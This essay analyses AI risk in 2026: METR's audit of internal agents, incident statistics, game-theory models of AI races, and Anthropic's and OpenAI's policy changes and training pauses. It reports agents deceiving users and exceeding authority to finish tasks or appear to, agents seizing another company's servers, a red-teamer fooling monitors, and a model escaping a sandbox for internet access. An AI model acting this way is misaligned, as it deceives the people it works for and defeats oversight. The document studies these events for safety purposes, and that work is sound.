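In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tried to assess the danger before anything went wrong, by examining the agents that AI companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to confidential information about how they used and monitored the models.

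METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without any person's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings on the agents' means, motive and opportunity.

The agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were clearly weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

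Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face attack fits this pattern quite well, since even the agents that seized servers were trying to pass a test.

The companies' monitors caught many instances of bad behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the researcher planned these attacks in private notes, and monitors that had read the notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. The leading models need to reason in words to do anything difficult, so monitors have a chance to read their plans. This protection is valuable, but it would disappear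 if models learned to do hard reasoning without writing it down. The Mythos 5 case also shows that a monitor can read the reasoning and still be misled.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this to change within months. For several days during the July incident, hundreds of agents pursued unauthorised projects and controlled another company's servers. This wasn't quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had launched every agent. As METR had predicted, the agents didn't last once people started looking for them.

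METR acknowledges several weaknesses in the audit. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information, so outsiders can't tell whether any did. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR disclosed this only when it considered the details highly relevant. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. The audit probably gives a fair picture of companies willing to be examined, but a company with something to hide could easily have withdrawn.

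### What incident counts measure

METR collected 44 incidents. It found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. In 25 cases, the agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from the logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case if anyone had applied it.

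A count of public cases can show that a kind of behaviour occurs, but not how often. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests, but its report included only those it considered most interesting. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more than its competitors.

The number of known incidents is roughly

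*incidents that happened × share that somebody notices × share that somebody reports.*

Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in a year, and companies notice a tenth of them and report half of those. The public count is 50. If the companies double their monitoring the next year and notice a fifth, the count rises to 100 even though the agents behave as before. A company that improves its monitoring may therefore look more dangerous than one that never checks its logs and so reports no incidents.

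People may notice only a small share of incidents. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations that its models had attacked, and neither had detected the intrusion. In August, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed, including one of an attack in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. METR can't rule out much worse incidents that companies failed to notice or chose not to mention.

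### Why the absence of a catastrophe proves little

People have run AI agents an enormous number of times, and no run is known to have caused a catastrophe. This is some evidence of safety, because if present agents caused a catastrophe once in every thousand runs, it would be widely known by now.

Assessors give weight to a clean record. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 enabling a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low, and said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody had yet found the January attack. That attack involved an early version of the model in a test, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote, but it shows that a record can look cleaner than it is because some incidents haven't been found yet.

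Even if the record were perfectly accurate, a million independent runs without a catastrophe would not rule out a rate of about three per million, by the same rule of thumb as for clean safety tests. If companies then ran ten million similar agents, that rate would produce about 30 catastrophes.

The runs also have to be independent, and in the July incident they were far from it. Tens of thousands of agents ran in the same tests and used the same package store, and one agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others within hours. If a million runs come in 1,000 batches, and all the agents in a batch stay safe or go wrong together, the record contains only 1,000 independent trials. Even if none of those trials ends in disaster, the true rate could still be three disasters per thousand batches.

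Most past runs shouldn't count as evidence about catastrophic risk, because the agent lacked the ability or the access to cause a catastrophe. An agent that reserved the wrong library book in 2024 couldn't have brought down a power grid, whatever its inclinations, so the fact that it didn't tells us nothing about whether a more capable agent would. If agents had both the ability and the access in only 1,000 of a million runs, the relevant sample size is 1,000, even if every run was independent.

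## What models of competition predict

The objection from competition is that developers won't use a safe design even if one exists. In the strongest version of this objection, a safe agent costs more to run or reaches the market six months late. The developer that adopts it earns less, so it has less to spend on its next model, and customers move to a rival that skipped the safe design. After a few rounds, all the leading systems come from developers that skipped it. This can happen even if every chief executive sincerely prefers the safe agent, because each may reason that if one firm slows down, a rival will press ahead (Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026). A conscientious developer may even race because it trusts itself more than whoever would otherwise win.

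Economists and philosophers have turned this argument into mathematical models, which make it easier to see what the argument depends on.

### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies are competing to build a powerful AI system, and the winner gains 100. Each company can work carefully or fast. The winner's system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if the company worked carefully and a 30% chance if it worked fast. A disaster leaves both companies with nothing. If both companies work the same way, each wins half the time, but a fast company beats a careful one 90% of the time.

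If both are careful, each can expect 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5. If only one is fast, it can expect 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63, and its careful rival 0.1 × 0.95 × 100 = 9.5. If both are fast, each can expect 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 47.5 | 9.5 |
| Company is fast | 63 | 35 |

Each company does better by going fast, whatever its rival does, so both go fast. Each then has an expected payoff of 35, compared with 47.5 if both had been careful, and the chance of disaster is 30% instead of 5%.

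Competition between AI companies is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all of them do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects (Dasdan, 2026, *The Tragedy of Productivity*). A promise to be careful doesn't help, because each company gains by breaking it whether or not the others keep theirs.

Two companies may both stay careful if they expect to compete many times, because each can threaten to go fast from then on if the other breaks its promise to be careful. But the threat works only if there will be later rounds, and there may be none if the first company to build a superintelligence wins for good.

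### When the problem is trust

So far, each company has cared only about winning. Suppose instead that each values a rival's safe success at 60, perhaps because a disease that a rival's AI cures is still cured. If both are careful, each now expects

*0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60) = 76.*

If both companies are careful, one that switched to fast would expect only 68.7, so neither has a reason to switch. If both are fast, each expects 56, and one that switched to careful would expect 47.3, so both being fast is also stable.

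Being careful is now the better choice for a company only if it thinks there is at least a 54% chance that its rival will be careful. Two companies that would both prefer to be careful may therefore race because neither trusts the other to be careful.

With these numbers, racing is the only stable outcome if each company values the other's safe success at less than about 41. Between 41 and 91, racing and being careful are both stable, and above 91, only being careful is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries using similar quantities, the size of the winner's advantage and the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence. In that model, a country can favour a moratorium out of self-interest alone.

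*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that countries undervalue waiting when they fear that coming second would threaten their existence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, and warn that an American attempt to get there first could provoke China into racing. In the game, this would be a player who prepares for a fast rival and so convinces that rival to go fast.

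Fudenberg and Koh get the same three outcomes without any goodwill. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how quickly to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate of its own. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm's AI stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that line, a disaster may strike at any time and end both firms' profits. In the simplest version, the danger beyond the line is a constant rate *λ*, and the outcome depends on how *λ* compares with two cutoffs:

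*(1 − g)(α − β)* and *(1 − g)α.*

Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full development speed, *α* is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. If *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain restraint. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and restraint are both stable. Above 1, restraint is stable but permanent racing isn't.

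In one example from the middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses only about 1.5% of its expected profit, but that is enough to make it race. Faster safety progress helps, because raising *g* to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4. A danger of 0.45, which previously ruled out restraint, would then rule out permanent racing.

This implies that firms race hardest when they have the least to fear. A danger could be too small to make two firms slow down to protect their profits and still be far too large for everyone else.

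### How much rivals should know about each other

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

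The model measures hostility by a number called enmity, *e*. At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A team that values a rival's safe success at 60 out of 100, as in the game above, has an enmity of 0.4.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to a safe rival. But it also adds to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which with *n* teams is one case in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when

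*s = µ/(en),*

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and a maximum capability of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.4, they choose full safety and the danger disappears.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader needs only enough of an advantage to make overtaking it pointless, so it sets its safety to its lead divided by the enmity. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, its safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. The runner-up could overtake it only by abandoning all precautions, which would make a disaster certain. A leader that was ahead by 1 or more could be completely safe.

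Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both cases, but companies that constantly test their models and publish the scores can't remain ignorant. It is more realistic to compare the last two rows, where the better option depends on how hostile the teams are and how much capability matters. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) explain why in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. States that learn about their rivals' capabilities may compete less if they find that they are far apart, or cut safety drastically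 if they find that they are close. In the paper's model, public information is less dangerous overall than private information.

Fudenberg and Koh give a further reason to prefer openness. If a firm can hide a new model until release, it can secretly break an agreement and build up a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of danger, restraint may then last only if the delay between building and releasing a model is short enough. In Armstrong and colleagues' analysis, teams choose their safety level once and never react, so learning about their rivals can lead them to cut safety but can't help them detect cheating. Real developers watch each other for years, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can respond to each other seems closer to the truth.

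### Cheaper safety and faster racing

If safe designs lose because they are slow or expensive, better research might make them competitive. In the earlier example of two companies that care only about winning, suppose new tools helped careful companies keep up, so that a fast company beat a careful one only 60% of the time. Being careful would then yield 47.5 against a careful rival, compared with 42 for going fast, and 38 against a fast rival, compared with 35. Both companies would therefore choose to be careful, and the chance of disaster would fall from 30% to 5% without a treaty or goodwill.

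A company can have good reason to be careful even if safety still puts it at a competitive disadvantage. Here the careful company loses three contests in five against a fast one, but it accepts this because a disaster would ruin it too. With these numbers, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does, as long as a fast company beats a careful one less than about 63% of the time.

Other research makes fast work less dangerous, but it can raise the overall chance of disaster. Suppose it cuts the risk of fast work from 30% to 15%. Against a careful rival, working fast then yields 51, while working carefully yields 47.5. Against a fast rival, the figures are 42.5 and 38. Both companies therefore switch to working fast, and the chance of disaster triples from 5% to 15%. This is an extreme case of risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer technology by taking more risks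 with it.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), risk compensation cancels only part of the benefit. The paper models three laboratories that each divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. The dangerous period begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts in every field. Laboratories that race get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that would be best for the three laboratories, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

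Gan then models a 25% increase in the productivity of safety research. If the laboratories did not speed up in response, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they do speed up, raising the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. For the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

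The three laboratories in the model race because a head start improves their chance of winning the market, and because each counts only a third of the danger its speed creates. Removing the reward for a head start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. Making each laboratory count all the danger it creates would instead cut it to 33%. If one laboratory slowed down on its own, the risk would fall much less than under a rule that binds all three, because its rivals would slow down only partly.

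Gan also considers what would happen if every laboratory immediately published all its findings about capabilities. No laboratory could get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and aren't forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, and sets the value of a head start so that the laboratories race at the assumed speed. Slowing down helps only because safety knowledge accumulates in the meantime. If it didn't, delay would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule wouldn't slow anyone down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to think that time matters. AI systems at each level of ability can help with safety research until better ones replace them, so if development goes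 twice as fast, each generation has half as long to help.

### When regulation helps and when it hurts

A regulator could forbid developers from skipping safety precautions to work faster. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when such a rule would leave developers better off. In their model, developers who skip precautions progress *s* times as fast as those who take them, but run a risk *p* of a setback in which they lose everything. Over time, developers copy whichever approach does better.

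When the prize is large and close, the benefit of everyone skipping safety, compared with everyone being safe, is roughly (1 − *p*)*s*. All developers would therefore be better off safe if

*p > 1 − 1/s.*

But they won't necessarily become safe by copying one another. A safe developer wins half the time against another safe one, and never against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer always beats a safe one and wins half the time against its own kind, and it also gets the prize sooner. Safety spreads only if the risk is high enough to cancel these advantages, which requires

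*p > 1 − 1/(3s).*

In a model where skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, regulation helps when the chance that skipping safety causes a setback is between 33% and about 78%. In that range, developers tend to skip safety even though this leaves them all worse off. Above 78%, the risk of a setback already deters them, so a rule changes nothing. Below 33%, a rule makes them worse off by slowing useful work. With more developers in the race, regulation is needed over a wider range of risks, because it is more likely that at least one of them will skip safety and win.

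The results differ when the prize is far off and developers depend on everyday income. Safe developers then do well without help and may even be too cautious. In some of these cases, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking.

Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average gains. In extensions of the model, a setback can also hurt the other developers, but welfare never includes people outside the race. The lower threshold makes sense for a failed product launch, but the result doesn't imply that governments should tolerate a 30% chance of catastrophe. If the harm were mass deaths, the people at risk would care little whether developers came out ahead on average.

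### People playing the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave as these models predict. Players recruited online competed in pairs, each running a company in a technology race. In every round, a player chose between Safe, which moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2.

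A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that differed between groups. The analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs:

| Maximum risk of a setback | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 90% | 56% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. They found no support for either prediction. They added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved.

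The rules may partly explain why a higher maximum risk made so little difference. Over nine rounds against a rival who always played Safe, a single Unsafe move was enough to win the whole prize, and it carried only a 10% risk of a setback even in the most dangerous version of the game.

In a further, unplanned analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This fits the trust problem, in which people are careful as long as they expect the same from others. The result doesn't prove that one player's move caused the other's, because both had been reacting to each other since the start.

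The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the two fullest analyses, players who had just seen both sides play Safe were more likely to choose Unsafe if they were behind, but the effect was statistically significant in only one (p = 0.048, compared with p = 0.113 in the other). In a simpler analysis, the effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The players also had only a few pounds at stake, and a setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt people outside the race.

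### What the models assume

All of these models assume that safety conflicts with speed, but the severity of the conflict varies greatly between safeguards. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data puts almost no burden on a developer, while CaMeL cut the number of tasks that one model completed by about a third. Safeguards like filtering create hardly any dilemma, and one that made a product more reliable might even help a company win. The objection from competition is strongest against designs that burden developers heavily, such as Scientist AI.

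Most of the models also include only the competitors' own losses. In the two-company game, the companies' best joint outcome still carries a 5% chance of disaster, and Gan's common rule leaves a 6% chance of catastrophe. Gan notes that the rule maximises the laboratories' joint payoff and leaves out losses to everyone else. Even if all developers agreed to take the level of care that was best for them as a group, the risk to the public could therefore still be far too high.

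The least realistic assumption is that developers know the risks. A company can't measure whether its methods carry a 5% or a 30% chance of catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened and there is no data from which to estimate a rate. If the two companies that value each other's safe success at 60 both wrongly believe that fast work carries a 10% risk instead of 30%, each expects 86.7 from going fast against a careful rival and 76 from being careful. They then race even if they trust each other completely.

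A company that overestimated the risk would be more careful but also more likely to lose the race. Races therefore favour developers that underestimate the danger, and one such developer may be enough to cause a disaster. If each of ten developers independently has a 10% chance of underestimating the danger, the chance that at least one does is about 65%.

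## What AI companies have done under competition

Models of competition predict that a developer will abandon a safety measure that puts it at a disadvantage to rivals that haven't adopted it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how much speed to give up for safety. Anthropic's decision in February fits the prediction well, but several decisions after the attack on Hugging Face don't.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

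Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic also promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, so it would have had to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

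Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise, which had bound Anthropic whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the objection from competition, from a company that has usually been more openly cautious than its rivals. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation hasn't arisen yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

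The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for models that could help someone with basic scientific training make a known type of biological or chemical weapon. Its commitments fall short of its recommendations for models that could help expert teams develop far worse weapons, where security becomes very expensive. It recommends that developers protect such models well enough to stop even well-funded groups from stealing them. Anthropic itself promises only to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of misuse.

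Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which aren't binding and on which it grades itself. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in response to its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a significant lead in highly capable models | Delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps the lead |
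| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their level of safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic will be careful when it is well ahead, much like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, whose safety level depends on the size of its lead. It will also be careful when it has strong evidence that everyone else is, but this condition is hard to meet. If there were five competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting such evidence about each, it would have evidence about all five only a third of the time. Neither condition covers a close race against a careless rival, where the objection expects companies to cut safety.

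Anthropic has since softened this a little. A revision in April added that the company may consider pausing in other situations, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing", which leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgment at the time.

### Was the change reasonable?

Anthropic (2026) defends the change partly by describing what went right under the old policy. The company built better filters against chemical and biological misuse because of its promise, and in May 2025 it introduced the stricter safeguards at a reasonable cost. The next levels looked harder to meet. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies, which one company can't supply through its own effort.

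Capability tests had also failed to give clear answers. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy, which seems right, because a strict promise is less useful than a modest one if the company plans to reinterpret it.

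Still, a promise to pause matters most when keeping it requires a sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before keeping it had required one. Every other developer can also make Anthropic's argument, declining to pause because the others might not. If they all do, nobody pauses, even if none of them is especially reckless. In the trust game described earlier, a company is careful only if it expects its rival to be. Anthropic's announcement gives a rival less reason to expect Anthropic to be careful, unless the rival is itself prepared to be careful and to prove it.

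Rivals also have to consider how easily Anthropic can change its policy, which it revised four times between February and July. Some changes strengthened outside scrutiny. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in Anthropic's governance, can now request external reviews and must approve the reviewers. Other changes loosened requirements. Anthropic used to share the full Risk Report with all staff who had regular clearance, but now guarantees access only to at least 200 employees. It also twice rewrote the threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under the current version, AI could dramatically speed up progress without crossing one part of the threshold, provided that other factors slowed progress by as much. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

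Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind planned for the possibility that competition would make their safeguards too hard to maintain. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 says that the company's adoption of the measures it describes might depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. OpenAI's clause is probably the easiest of the three for outsiders to hold a company to, because it requires a public statement.

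### OpenAI's two pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its own model development, which the simplest version of the objection rules out. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it looked for more evidence of good behaviour in smaller runs. It also stopped other research until staff could move it to more secure systems.

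OpenAI attributed the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence, on 7 August, that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, so the company kept at least part of a written promise. It also began rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explains that most of the document dated from 2023, and that models were now approaching or reaching dangers that its writers had only imagined.

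OpenAI also accepted the extra computation required by its new monitoring, which covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools, as well as every use of Astra with tools. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every word or piece of a word it produces, and pass anything suspicious to AI systems that investigate it using more computing power. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models, not counting the computation used to adjust them during training.

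That figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share of its computation it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes. Monitoring would add 10% to the company's total computation if the share is half, and 2% if it is a tenth. A spokesperson said OpenAI wouldn't pass the cost on to customers.

The August pause is good evidence because OpenAI slowed down while it trailed its closest rival, Anthropic, which was publicly declining to do the same. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made slowing down unnecessary, and had pointed to a 186-page risk report. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported that OpenAI's revenue grew to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and that its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some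 shareholders were disappointed.

The pause may have been a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, since customers wouldn't have noticed it for months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

A second pause followed in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model triggered it on 20 September by escaping a restricted training environment. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and that training resumed on 1 October. If the pause began after the escape, it lasted eleven days at most. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and fixed the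 flaws they found.

This episode tempers the good news from August, because OpenAI had announced better isolation from the internet only a month before a model got online. A developer can make substantial sacrifices for safety and still not be safe. METR and Redwood Research separately reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

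### A letter asking for help to slow down

In July, before either pause, staff and leaders of several AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The AI Daily Brief lists press reports that more than 1,100 AI workers backed the letter and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies.

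The letter's signatories asked for technical and political tools that would make a coordinated slowdown possible later, but they did not commit to slowing down. People caught in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want such tools. The letter is therefore consistent with the objection from competition, and one could even read it as 1,100 people in the industry agreeing with that objection.

Still, a public letter with signatures from competing companies gives rivals useful information and makes them less likely to race merely because they mistrust each other. Later, in September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that laboratories may need to slow development as AI automates more research and monitoring becomes less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports joint action by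 the leading laboratories, together with government measures that change their incentives, and promises detailed proposals for pacing "soon".

### What Anthropic did in the autumn

A month after defending its pace, Anthropic changed its position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He thought such a group might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months, and urged every leading company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

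Anthropic then took three steps without waiting for anyone else.

Anthropic's earliest step was to promise access to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with much the same access as employees. They check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November, Anthropic had begun working with some. Embedded evaluators do little to slow a company down, but they expose its secrets and mistakes. Fudenberg and Koh identified a weakness that these evaluators also address, which is that restraint may break down if a firm can build a new model in secret. A rival has more reason to believe that Anthropic has slowed down if an embedded evaluator can confirm it.

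In November, Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period, during which it may not use a new model to build more capable ones. This is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds the next one faster. If a generation takes 180 days to develop, the waiting period adds about 8%, and the actual delay is probably smaller because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If AI can develop its successor in 14 days, the waiting period doubles that to 28. However fast the AI becomes, the company can't develop more than about 26 generations a year.

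The waiting period would barely slow a company now and would cause a serious delay only when AI improves itself very quickly. That makes the rule easy to adopt, but a company might not keep it. Once AI was improving that quickly, a rival without a waiting period would advance twice as fast, just when falling behind mattered most. Anthropic's earlier promise to pause also put off the serious delay until later, and Anthropic withdrew the promise before that point.

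The value of a waiting period also depends on what testers can find during it, and two weeks is a short time to find a hidden fault. OpenAI took longer than that to act on its agents' message board, and Anthropic took months to discover an attack by one of its own models.

The most expensive step was Anthropic's delay of its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. Anthropic's February policy had promised less protection against theft than it recommended. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay didn't follow a particular incident.

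Amodei calls a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay that no rival matched would use up almost half of it. Anthropic's chips stay in use during the pause, though. In a discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter asks whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to post-training, which it would have had to do anyway. Another replies that a fake pause would be a serious breach that an employee would probably expose. The embedded evaluators might be able to settle the question if their agreement lets them report on it.

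### The race to the top

Amodei thinks voluntary steps like these can matter beyond one company through what he calls a "race to the top," in which a company adopts a responsible practice, profits from it, and so gives competitors a reason to copy it. He does not mean a race to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

Amodei's main example of how safety practices spread between companies is hiring. Suppose a researcher has offers from two companies and chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice. Amodei asks the researcher to tell the other company why. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. Safety techniques spread more directly, because competitors can copy them once somebody publishes them.

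This mechanism is sensible and fits the two-company game, where both companies choose to be careful once careful work is less of a handicap. Better safety tools reduced the handicap in that game, and attracting better researchers and more customers would reduce it too. The mechanism should work best for practices that outsiders can see and care about, such as a published policy. A job candidate can't easily tell, for example, how much of a company's training its monitors cover.

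There is some evidence beyond the hiring story. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, and that some companies introduced similar filters against biological misuse. California, New York and the EU have since started to require such frameworks. These facts are public, though Anthropic is the one citing them.

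Competition for staff or customers may not be why OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote safety policies. Governments were asking companies for such policies in the same period, at international summits in November 2023 and May 2024, so the two companies might have written theirs anyway. The measures that spread were also fairly cheap, since a policy document costs little and Anthropic describes its stricter biological safeguards as affordable. Exceptions that let a company loosen its safeguards when rivals are careless spread across the industry too, so companies' policies can become more alike without becoming stricter.

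The events of 2026 fit poorly with the idea of a race to the top, in which Anthropic is supposed to lead by example. OpenAI slowed down in August while Anthropic was arguing against slowing down. When Anthropic changed its mind, Amodei cited faster progress and the Hugging Face attack, but not OpenAI's pause. Shared alarm explains both companies' behaviour better. OpenAI's example may have made Anthropic's decision easier, but only by reassuring it that a rival had also slowed.

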